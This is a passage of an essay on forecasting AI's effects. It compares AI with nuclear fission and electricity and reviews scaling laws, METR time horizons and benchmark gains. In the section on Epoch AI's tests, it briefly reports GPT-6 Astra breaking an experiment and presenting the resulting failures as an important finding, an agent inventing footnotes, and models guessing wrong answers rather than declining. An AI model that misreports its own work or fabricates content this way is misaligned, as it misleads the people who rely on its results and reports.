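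Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. Enthusiasts say that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics answer that clinical trials will still take years. Both views are incomplete. Suppose that discovering a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight. If AI made discovery instantaneous, the total would fall from twelve years to eight, so new drugs would arrive only 1.5 times as fast, however intelligent the AI. If regulators and researchers could also halve the testing time, the total would fall to four years, and drugs would arrive three times as fast. Kapoor and colleagues therefore start an analysis with the bottleneck and ask which parts of it people could change.

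The figures on use support the AI Futures Project's expectations. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, so the technology has reached individuals very quickly. AI companies have also adopted it as deeply as the group expected. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions the month before. But Google DeepMind, one of the companies with the fewest obstacles to using AI, reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

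The figures on economic effects favour Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Todd found no large change in output or employment by late 2026. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in July was less than 0.1% of world output, though revenue excludes any value users get beyond what they pay. DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, cites a finding that only 1% of firms call their use of AI "mature", meaning that it changes workflows and decisions on a large scale. He compares the rest to factories that had installed an electric generator without reorganising around it. Firms' descriptions of themselves are a crude measure, and the 2024 estimate of working hours is too old to describe the present.

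Regulation can hold back a technology that performs well on average, as it has with self-driving cars. Kapoor and colleagues complain that people resist these cars even though they are safer than human drivers. According to Fortune, Waymo, which runs the largest American service, found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. California still barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026 after several drove into a construction closure. People could estimate the crash rate fairly well from test results, but they could not have used those results to predict which rare mistakes would alarm a regulator.

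The evidence so far fits both camps, since both expected AI to be widely used by now but not to have transformed the economy. They disagree about what happens if AI can do nearly everything its developers do. In 2025, the AI Futures Project expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and make most obstacles irrelevant. Kapoor and colleagues reply that AI has advanced fastest on tasks whose results are easy to check. When they had frontier AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. If agents start producing research that such reviewers accept, the case for slow effects will depend much more on whether AI can speed up clinical trials, construction and legislation.

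### Effects that people can predict early

Three features made the atomic bomb's first use easier to predict than nuclear electricity or the electric factory. The effect was directly physical, so anyone who knew the energy released could estimate the damage. One determined user, the US government, paid for the work and decided when it was finished. And little else had to change before the bomb could be used, because the US already had aircraft that could carry it after some modification.

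| Effect | Directly physical? | One determined user? | Little else has to change? | Early forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive power of the first bombs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Good |
| Use of nuclear weapons in later wars | Partly; it also depends on fear of retaliation | No, several rival governments | Yes | Often much too high |
| Cheap nuclear electricity | Partly; cost depends mostly on construction | No, many utilities, regulators and voters | No | Much too optimistic |
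| Higher factory output from electric motors | Partly; most of the gain came from reorganisation | No, thousands of firms | No | Right about the direction, poor on timing |

A few cases chosen with hindsight can suggest a rule but can't test it. X-rays, which are not on the list, offer a modest check. Wilhelm Röntgen announced them at the end of 1895, with a photograph of the bones in his wife's hand, and within weeks doctors were using them to find fractures and bullets. The effect was directly physical, and many laboratories already owned the equipment. X-rays had no single determined user, but each doctor could decide alone whether to use them, which seems to have worked just as well.

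By this standard, forecasters should be more confident about AI's effects on software and computer security, where one company or attacker can act without waiting for others, than about its effects on national output or life expectancy. But the less predictable effects could easily be larger. In 1895, the electric motor's effect on the coal bill was the easiest to measure, but it turned out to be one of the least important.

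## How far AI resembles nuclear fission

People who expect AI to have very large effects often compare it with nuclear fission rather than with electric motors. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website for Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells a story about Enrico Fermi. The physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi, on Szilard's behalf, about the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi first answered "Nuts!", then called it a "remote possibility", which he put at 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if they might die of it.

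Soares and Yudkowsky draw two morals from the story. The first is that people can sometimes see that a technology is possible before anyone builds it, and so know that a drastic change is coming. The second is that first intuitions are a poor guide to such changes, even for a leading expert. They reject the moral that every remote chance of death is worth worrying about, because a small enough chance is not. They suspect that a chain reaction just felt crazy to Fermi, and ask what physical argument he had. But in early 1939 nobody had measured whether fission released neutrons, so his 10% estimate may have been fair, and the story supports the first moral better than the second.

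In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept that AI resembles electricity in having many uses and the printing press in its cultural impact, but they object that these comparisons play down the danger to national security. They prefer the comparison with nuclear fission, so they liken AI chips to uranium and propose a form of deterrence modelled on the Cold War. Their choice is sensible if they want to explain a danger that they have established in some other way. But the comparison can't also be evidence for the danger, because they chose it to emphasise that danger.

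Scholars have used the comparison for many other purposes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them into four problem areas: early attempts to control a new technology, international security, international institutions and treaties, and domestic safety regulation. Critics often object that AI and nuclear technology are too different for such lessons. Hatz replies that many uses of the analogy don't require close similarity. Nuclear strategy supplies concepts such as deterrence, failed policies serve as warnings, and old proposals for international control make equally radical ideas for AI easier to discuss.

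She is right about these uses, but her search left out works that mention the analogy without studying a nuclear case or theory in any depth, so most of her sample probably came from people who already found the analogy useful. None of these uses is enough to support a forecast. Someone can borrow the concept of deterrence without believing that AI will matter as much as the bomb did, but anyone who infers the size of AI's effects from the bomb's has to show that similar causes are at work.

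### Comparing the two cases

The table sets out the main similarities and differences, and which kind of claim each one bears on.

| | Nuclear fission (source case) | AI (target case) | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known similarities | Grew out of openly published research | Grew out of openly published research | Governance |
| | Civilian and military uses | Civilian and military uses | Effects, governance |
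| | Prominent scientists warned of the dangers early | Prominent scientists warn of the dangers | Governance |
| | Needs uranium, which few countries could process | Needs advanced chips, which few companies can make | Timing, governance |
| | Governments feared that a rival would be first | Governments and companies fear that a rival will be first | Timing, governance |
| Known differences | Physicists knew from theory what to measure | Researchers have measured trends but no agreed theory | Feasibility |
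| | A test explosion showed that the bomb worked | No agreed test for AGI | Feasibility, timing |
| | Nothing useful below the critical mass | Weaker versions already have over a billion users | Feasibility, effects |
| | Governments built the bomb in secret | Companies build AI with investors' money and sell it | Timing, governance |
| | A few specialised uses | Uses in almost every kind of work | Effects |
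| | Each new bomb needs more uranium or plutonium | Anyone who obtains a trained model's files can copy it | Governance |
| Not yet known | A chain reaction grows by itself once k passes 1 | Whether AI that improves AI would keep speeding up | Timing, effects |

All five similarities concern governance rather than feasibility. This helps explain why scholars of treaties and institutions find the comparison so useful, and why it is such poor evidence that anyone can build AGI.

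Only one similarity between AI and fission bears on effects, and it doesn't indicate how large they will be. Under Hesse's condition, the analogy supports expecting large effects from AI only if the features AI shares with fission are the ones that made fission's effects large. Those were the energy each reaction released and the neutrons that spread the reaction from nucleus to nucleus, and AI has neither. If AI's effects are large, it will be because machines can do mental work cheaply and in great quantity, and fission provides no evidence about that.

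A more general causal link may also apply to AI. The bomb changed how governments behaved because no rival had a defence against it. If AI gave one country a weapon that rivals couldn't defend against, other governments would probably react in some of the same ways. But we would need evidence about AI itself to judge whether it can supply such a weapon.

### AI on the tests of secure foundations

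AI does best on independent replication. Many companies in several countries have trained large language models and found similar abilities.

AI also has a partial existence proof in the human brain, which shows that human-level intelligence is physically possible on about 20 watts. As with birds and the Sun, though, the differences limit what this proves. Engineers train neural networks with an algorithm that the brain doesn't appear to use, on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The brain is also not an existence proof for superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than the best people at nearly everything. There are good reasons to doubt that human ability is a ceiling. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and brain cells rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, while a chip runs through billions of steps a second. But these reasons don't show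 how far a machine could surpass people.

It is harder to say whether people know the governing laws. Engineers understand the chips very well, but a forecaster needs to know what a network will be able to do after training. The nearest thing to a law is a scaling law, a measured regularity that relates a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

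L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28.

Here L is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, N is how many adjustable numbers the network contains, and D is how many pieces of text it trains on. When N is 70 billion and D is 1.4 trillion, L is about 1.94. Making both N and D ten times larger takes about a hundred times the computing power and lowers L to 1.81.

Companies have used formulas like this to plan expensive training runs. But the exponents come from fitting curves to data, and no agreed theory explains why they have these values or how far they will hold. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted much of the same data in 2024, they got 1.82 instead of 1.69 for the first term, the lowest error any model could reach. Under the revised formula, no network, however large, could reach the 1.81 that the original predicts.

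A forecast of AI's effects also needs a second step, from L to abilities people care about. Nobody can tell from a fall of 0.13 in prediction error whether a model will be able to prove a theorem or manage a project. Frisch and Peierls didn't need this second step, because the energy they calculated was the effect they wanted to predict.

No known quantity in AI plays the part of the multiplication factor. The best candidate is the strength of the loop in which AI helps to build better AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into three stages: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Suppose that each improvement leads, through all three stages, to another one r times as large. If r is 0.5, the improvements add up to

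1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2,

or twice the first one. If r stays above 1, each improvement is larger than the last, and progress speeds up until something outside the loop limits it.

The best evidence so far comes from an examination of Anthropic's internal data by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

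Davidson concluded that the first stage of the loop is much stronger than he had thought. He still thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold back the second stage, and he calls runaway progress "far from inevitable".

Even an exact doubling wouldn't show whether r is above 1. A pile of uranium with a k of 0.5 also doubles the number of neutrons supplied to it, and then the chain stops. Fermi could measure k in a small column to find out which side of the threshold he was on. The strength of the AI loop probably changes as AI gets better and as researchers use up the easier ideas, and nobody has a small version of the loop to measure in advance.

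AI doesn't pass the two remaining tests either. Companies plan larger training runs, but nobody has a design for AGI that an engineer could use to calculate a margin for error. Researchers also disagree about whether AGI needs an idea no one has had yet.

### Forecasting without a theory

One reply is that forecasting AI takes less theory than forecasting the bomb did, because AI systems of every size already do something useful and researchers can measure how much they improve each year. Physicists in 1939 had no weak atomic bombs to test and improve, since a mass of uranium below the critical size can't sustain a chain reaction.

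METR's time horizon is the best-known measurement. METR gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also done, and uses the time people took as the measure of difficulty. It then fits a curve to each system's results, which has roughly the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where p is the chance that the system succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, and b is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the length of task that the system completes half the time. This is the time horizon.

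The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR that public models were reaching up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks by November 2026. They found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. If that continued for another year, it would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

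Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, has tried forecasting from this trend. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised that to 24 because progress might have sped up. Seven weeks later a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to the original 24, though METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is not exact. Cotra's forecast used no theory of intelligence and was still fairly accurate ten months later.

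The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons. METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as its exact difficulty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in those times and for people who failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting people's failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

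Physicists could measure fission in neutrons and joules, but it is also unclear what quantity is doubling in AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like those on a thermometer. If so, people can say that one model is better than another, but not that ability itself is growing exponentially.

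The tasks may also be unrepresentative. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The newest models had, however, improved from "clearly below the bar" to borderline within a year.

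Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with company records of the work employees give to AI. For the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The 80% standard may exaggerate these gaps, because if a fifth of employees' requests were impossible or badly described, no AI could succeed more than 80% of the time, even on the shortest tasks. OpenAI's internal figure grew between June and October 2026, but much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted.

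For the next year or so, and for work that is easy to check, the trend in AI time horizons is a better basis for forecasts than any comparison with fission. It is less useful for predicting when AI will transform society. Fermi also extrapolated, from small piles to a large one, but he knew that the chain reaction would sustain itself once k, the neutron multiplication factor, reached 1. Nobody knows which time horizon, if any, would mark a similar threshold for AI.

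### Objections from historians

In about 2019, when people were calling for a Manhattan Project for AI, the historian Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina criticised the comparison in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. They point out that physicists understood the nucleus before the project began, while nobody understands the principles of intelligence. The project also had a clear goal, and everyone at the first test knew that it had succeeded, whereas researchers don't agree on how they would recognise AGI. Their other three differences are that the war brought the world's experts together under military control, that the government spent about $30 billion in today's money on one project, and that fear of a German bomb motivated everyone.

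The point about money is out of date, because single companies now spend several times as much on data centres in a year. The point about principles is also somewhat weaker now, because companies have made AI far more capable since 2019 without first working out how intelligence works. But it is still a good reason to be unsure where progress will stop. Martin and Halina also overstate how complete the physics was in 1942, since nobody discovered the problem with reactor-made plutonium until 1944. Their remark about AGI is still correct, but it matters less to someone forecasting a particular effect, such as how much software AI will write.

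They accept one similarity between AI and nuclear fission. They expect AI researchers to have little say in how governments use AI, just as the scientists who built the bomb had little say in how governments used it.

The economic historian Adam Tooze objects to historical comparisons in general. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he argues that people who are uncertain about the present turn to history and find a story with a tolerable ending, such as a nuclear arms race in which leaders managed the danger and the West won. He thinks they then underestimate how new their own situation is. He notices that they talk about the Manhattan Project more than about Hiroshima.

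This describes Soares and Yudkowsky poorly, since they use fission to alarm their readers. It better fits Mueller's list of false alarms, and anyone who expects deterrence to work again because it has worked so far.

Tooze argues more specifically that "political economy" separates AI from the bomb, and he repeats a colleague's remark that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. A president could have ended the project with an order. AI companies have shareholders, lenders and customers who would lose from a halt, so stopping AI would probably be much harder, whatever scientists discovered about its risks. Anyone who proposes to slow AI down has to account for this difference, though it has no bearing on whether AGI is feasible.

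### Electricity, the Industrial Revolution, the brain and aliens

Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI to the electrical grid, which private companies built piece by piece and governments later regulated. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has compared AI to electricity for years, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari often compares it to an alien intelligence.

| Comparison | What people notice with it | What they tend to overlook | Most useful for |
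|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Many uses; gains come slowly, after firms reorganise | AI travels over networks that already exist, and can act on instructions | How fast the effects spread |
| Industrial Revolution | Machines replaced muscle and may now replace mental work | Steam engines could not plan, or help to design better engines | Wages and who gains |
| Human brain | Intelligence can arise from many simple connected parts | People can copy, speed up and own an AI system | Feasibility |
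| Aliens | AI may reason and fail in unfamiliar ways | People build AI, train it on human writing and can alter it | Behaviour of advanced systems |

People often choose a comparison that matches the forecast they already hold. Those who expect slow change compare AI to electricity, and those who fear losing control compare it to aliens. It is better to choose a different comparison for each claim. Electric motors are good evidence about how long factories take to reorganise, but not about whether machines can think.

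Unlike fission and electricity, the Industrial Revolution suggests that a technology can make a country much richer long before most of its workers benefit. British wages hardly rose for about the first fifty years, while the owners of the machines grew rich. But this is again one case, and AI might also learn the jobs that displaced workers move to, which the machines of that period could not do.

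### What the fission case supports

Fission refutes the rule that a laboratory finding always takes decades to have large effects, and the rule that governments never commit money before anyone has demonstrated a technology. It also shows that enormous effects can be real. It is therefore a mistake to dismiss forecasts about AI on any of these grounds. But one case can't establish the opposite rules, so none of this makes it likely that AI will follow the same course.

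Some lessons from nuclear fission apply to AI despite the differences between them, and the differences strengthen a few of those lessons. The philosopher Toby Ord, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, studied how Soviet spies obtained secrets from Los Alamos despite wartime security. He concludes that companies can't put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will give them a long lead at the end. This lesson probably applies even more strongly to AI, because a trained model is a set of files, which are easier to steal than a bomb factory. Inspection is probably also harder for AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency has had trouble enforcing rules about uranium, even though its inspectors can weigh and detect it, and software is harder to find.

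Other lessons from nuclear history are only suggestions. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead. A treaty that froze one country's lead in AI might fail for the same reason, although the Cold War was beginning in 1946, and rivals in other circumstances could reach an agreement. Governments could also consider controlling AI chips as they control uranium, but chips give off no radiation to detect, and a trained model can run on other people's chips.

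The deterrence proposal from Hendrycks and colleagues depends most heavily on the analogy. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state would hold back from seeking complete dominance through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the leading powers are already in this position.

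But Cold War deterrence threatened retaliation against a country that used nuclear weapons, not one developing them. The closer precedent is an attack on a rival's weapons programme, and that record is mixed. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not go ahead, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

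## What today's chatbots show about the abilities of future AI

When people predict what AI will be able to do, most think of a chatbot they have used rather than earlier technologies such as fission or the electric motor. If the chatbot failed at an easy task, they often conclude that AI will never do that kind of work.

"Chatbots cannot do X, so AI will not do X" is also an argument by analogy, with today's chatbots as the source case and later AI systems as the target case. It assumes that whatever makes chatbots fail at X will still be present in later systems. Anyone can demonstrate a failure by typing a question, but supporting this assumption requires knowing why the chatbot failed, which a list of mistakes doesn't show.

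### Why a chatbot fails

A chatbot can fail at a task because its developers trained it too little on similar tasks, because it lacks a necessary tool, because its design limits it, or because the task is impossible.

| Cause of the failure | Evidence that would point to it | How long it is likely to last |
|---|---|---|
| Too little training | The failure shrinks when developers train a similar model for longer or on more examples | Months to a few years |
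| Missing tools | The same model succeeds once it can run programs, search or keep notes | Until someone supplies the tool |
| Design of the system | The failure survives more training and better tools, but a system with another design succeeds | Until someone finds a better design |
| Nature of the task | Skilled people fail too, and the information needed does not exist | Permanently |

Chatbots fail at some tasks because the tasks are impossible. For example, no chatbot can forecast the weather for a particular day next year, and no future AI will be able to either. But if a skilled person can do a task that a chatbot can't, the chatbot must be failing for some other reason.

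People can easily mistake a missing tool for a deeper limit. Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding* describes an experiment from early 2024 by Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, and Martha Lewis of the University of Bristol. They used puzzles such as "If abcd changes to abce, what does ijkl change to?" People and language models both answered ijkm. When Mitchell and Lewis shuffled the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols, people still did well, but every GPT model they tested did worse. Mitchell concluded that the models lacked understanding, by which she means the ability to do the right thing in a new situation.

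The psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied that the new puzzles also required counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models did badly. They found that GPT-4 could solve such puzzles when it could write and run code, so at least part of the failure came from lacking that tool.

A more recent result shows how much the software around a model can matter. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 test with the standard software that connects models to the test. The same model got nearly everything right with a custom adapter, so its training and internal design can't explain the difference. However, an adapter made for one test may do some of the work that the test was meant to measure.

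Learning from experience is a more likely example of a design limit. After training, a chatbot's internal numbers normally stay fixed, so it can carry a lesson from one attempt to the next only by keeping notes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test in July of whether models get better at a complex board game with practice, and the results suggest they struggle to improve.

Models have also improved quickly at the strategy video game *Slay the Spire*. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, it took six months for the best models to go from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. But this compares newer models with older ones, so it doesn't show that any single model learned by playing. At the hardest setting, the best model won 20% of games, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

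Claims about design can also go out of date. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), Mitchell quoted a 2022 essay by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning: "A system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence." Developers now also train models on images, and on programming and mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. So even if LeCun and Browning are right about systems trained only on language, their claim may not hold for the systems people use today.

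### Old limits and later results

Two tests show how quickly claims about what AI cannot do can become outdated. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics test and includes research-level problems. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts their total value at $144,000, an average of $600 each. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well.

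| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | Best at launch | About 5% |
| | Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| | March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |
| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 | Best at launch | 2.5% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The first mathematics score comes from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, the next two from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and the last from Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers. Epoch AI revised the problem set during this period, so the scores are not exactly comparable, but a revision could hardly explain a rise this large.

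A model might score well because it saw the problems during training. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept back. If the model had memorised answers, it should have done better on the problems OpenAI had, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation for that score. Epoch AI did this check on GPT-5.4 Pro, six months before GPT-6 Astra came out.

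The freelance results are harder to interpret because the software around the models also changed. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which announced the July scores, notes that the newer models also used better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps. Some of the early failures may have been due to missing tools. Anthropic reported the November score, along with scores of about 21% for two other leading models. The best model still failed on nearly three projects in five.

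In the summer of 2025, the best AI model failed on about 19 out of 20 research-level mathematics problems, so someone who said that AI could not solve such problems was describing the evidence correctly. It would have been a mistake to expect this to last without knowing why the models failed. But AI's quick improvement on two tests doesn't show how often such limits are overcome, just as Rutherford's "moonshine" remark doesn't show how often experts are wrong.

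Many people also assume that chatbots will always make up answers when they don't know a fact. In the fall of 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how often leading models do this. The firm took the questions each model failed to answer correctly and counted how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

| Model | Share of such questions on which it guessed |
|---|---|
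| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Claude Opus 5.5 guessed about twelve times as often as Gemini 4 Argon, although Mantell and Stewart put the two only three points apart on Epoch AI's index of overall ability, at 169 and 166. A low rate doesn't mean a model knows more, since a model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of zero. But if models of similar ability differ this much, guessing must depend heavily on how developers train them and set them up.

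### Why progress on one task may not carry over

People impressed by these results often make the opposite mistake of concluding that every ability will follow because chatbots improved fast. This argument also depends on a causal premise, that whatever improved chatbots at mathematics will improve them at everything else.

Some of the improvement came from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Developers can have a model attempt huge numbers of these problems and reinforce whatever worked. This is much harder to do for a magazine article or a research plan, because people have to judge the result and may disagree.

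Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how AI agents did on three tasks from the researcher Anson Ho's own work. One agent had to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. The site worked but gave the wrong numbers. The second task was to write an article. After two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, the draft still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. The third was to copy a finished article into a newsletter. One agent copied the main text correctly but made up the footnotes.

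In February 2026, Ho estimated a 50% chance that AI would be able to do the website by late 2027, the copying by mid-2028 and the article by about the start of 2029. Ho himself found the article easier than the website, but he expected AI to master it later because writing is hard to grade and there is less money in automating it. By his figures, American software engineers earn a total of about $226 billion a year, roughly nine times the total for writers.

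The copying task shows that an ability can be far behind and still improve quickly. Ho cites a finding by METR that AI's time horizon was 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that use a screen than on other tasks, but was doubling about as fast, roughly twice a year. At that rate, work on a screen is about three years behind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has since reported a score of 72.6% on a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for the company's previous model.

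Epoch AI then tested six AI models on a wider range of its own work, giving them 11 tasks that included designing graphics, writing short reports and planning research. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee. It had one attempt and no human help. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the two best models met 65% of the requirements an employee's work would have to meet.

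Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' answers that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models. An employee would be expected to notice that the experiment was broken.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models met the contractor standard when analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements on average and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two scored nearly the same on Epoch AI's index of overall ability. Models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their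 first attempt and prefer their own work to better work by people.

A score of zero out of 11 tasks can make AI seem further from success than it is. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with probability q. Its chance of meeting all ten is then q¹⁰.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
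| 99% | 90% |

A model could improve from 65% to 82% without completing any of 11 tasks, then complete most of them after a similar improvement. Real requirements are not independent, and the last ones may be the hardest, so this table is not a sound basis for predicting a date. Hong and colleagues had already dropped one task, making a simple chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates making such charts.

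### Mitchell's argument about jagged abilities

In *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell gives a general reason to distrust inferences from AI's test results. We expect someone who passes a law exam to be able to do related legal work, because in people these skills usually go together. They often don't in AI, which can excel at one problem and fail at another that looks almost the same to us. This is why people call its abilities jagged. A law exam score is therefore much weaker evidence of a chatbot's legal ability than of a person's.

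She supports this with cases in which a system scored well on a test for reasons that might not hold outside it. Researchers at Apple took school mathematics problems and added irrelevant details, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Every model they tested did substantially worse. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. A network that identified cancerous skin lesions had partly learned to look for rulers, which often appeared in photographs of malignant lesions.

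Mitchell adds that a job is more than a list of separate tasks. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. Radiologists also decide how different tasks fit together and adapt when something unexpected happens, which a test of reading scans doesn't measure.

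Mitchell's argument counts against both mistakes described in this section. If AI's abilities don't go together as people's do, a single brilliant result or silly mistake is weak evidence of how competent an AI is in general. She says it is unclear whether anyone can yet predict AI's future accurately, which is a more careful conclusion than "AI will not do X".

The main reply is that her examples come mostly from older systems. The lesion study dates from 2018, and GPT-4 came out in 2023. More recent models have done well on material they could not have memorised, such as the FrontierMath problems that Epoch AI withheld. When Epoch AI tested models on a sequel to *Slay the Spire* released in 2026, GPT-6 Astra won 35% of games at the hardest setting. Her complaint about artificial tests also applies less to the Remote Labor Index, which uses projects that clients paid for and has people judge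 the results.

The gaps may be changing. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, finds in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that they are now mainly matters of taste and judgement rather than simple errors. He asked Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It built a website covering 35 major works, and he found no major errors. But the first version was dull, the next was childish, and the model identified neither problem until he pointed it out. These are one user's impressions, but they fit Epoch AI's results, in which models struggled most with work that called for judgement.

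Jagged abilities can all improve at once, so Mitchell's argument gives no reason to expect progress to stop. It is much stronger as a caution against predicting that AI will take over whole jobs, because an employer can't hand over a whole job while AI still fails at an essential part of it. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that models might be 6 to 12 months from doing everything software engineers do. By the autumn Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, but engineers still directed and reviewed the work.

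### A forecast of less than 1%

A forecaster can list everything that has to happen for AI to become transformative and estimate each part, rather than rely on a single impression of chatbots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for a contest run by Open Philanthropy. They estimated a 0.4% chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable human work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. The judges' own estimates for the contest's question ranged from about 10% to 45%.

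They estimated the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the results. The last column compares the steps with what people know in late 2026.

| Step | Probability | Product so far | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI | 60% | 60% | Much closer for work on a computer |
| AGI learns faster than people | 40% | 24% | Fast gains on checkable tasks; weak learning from experience |
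| Running cost below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% | Prices falling very fast |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% | Chatbots are little evidence either way |
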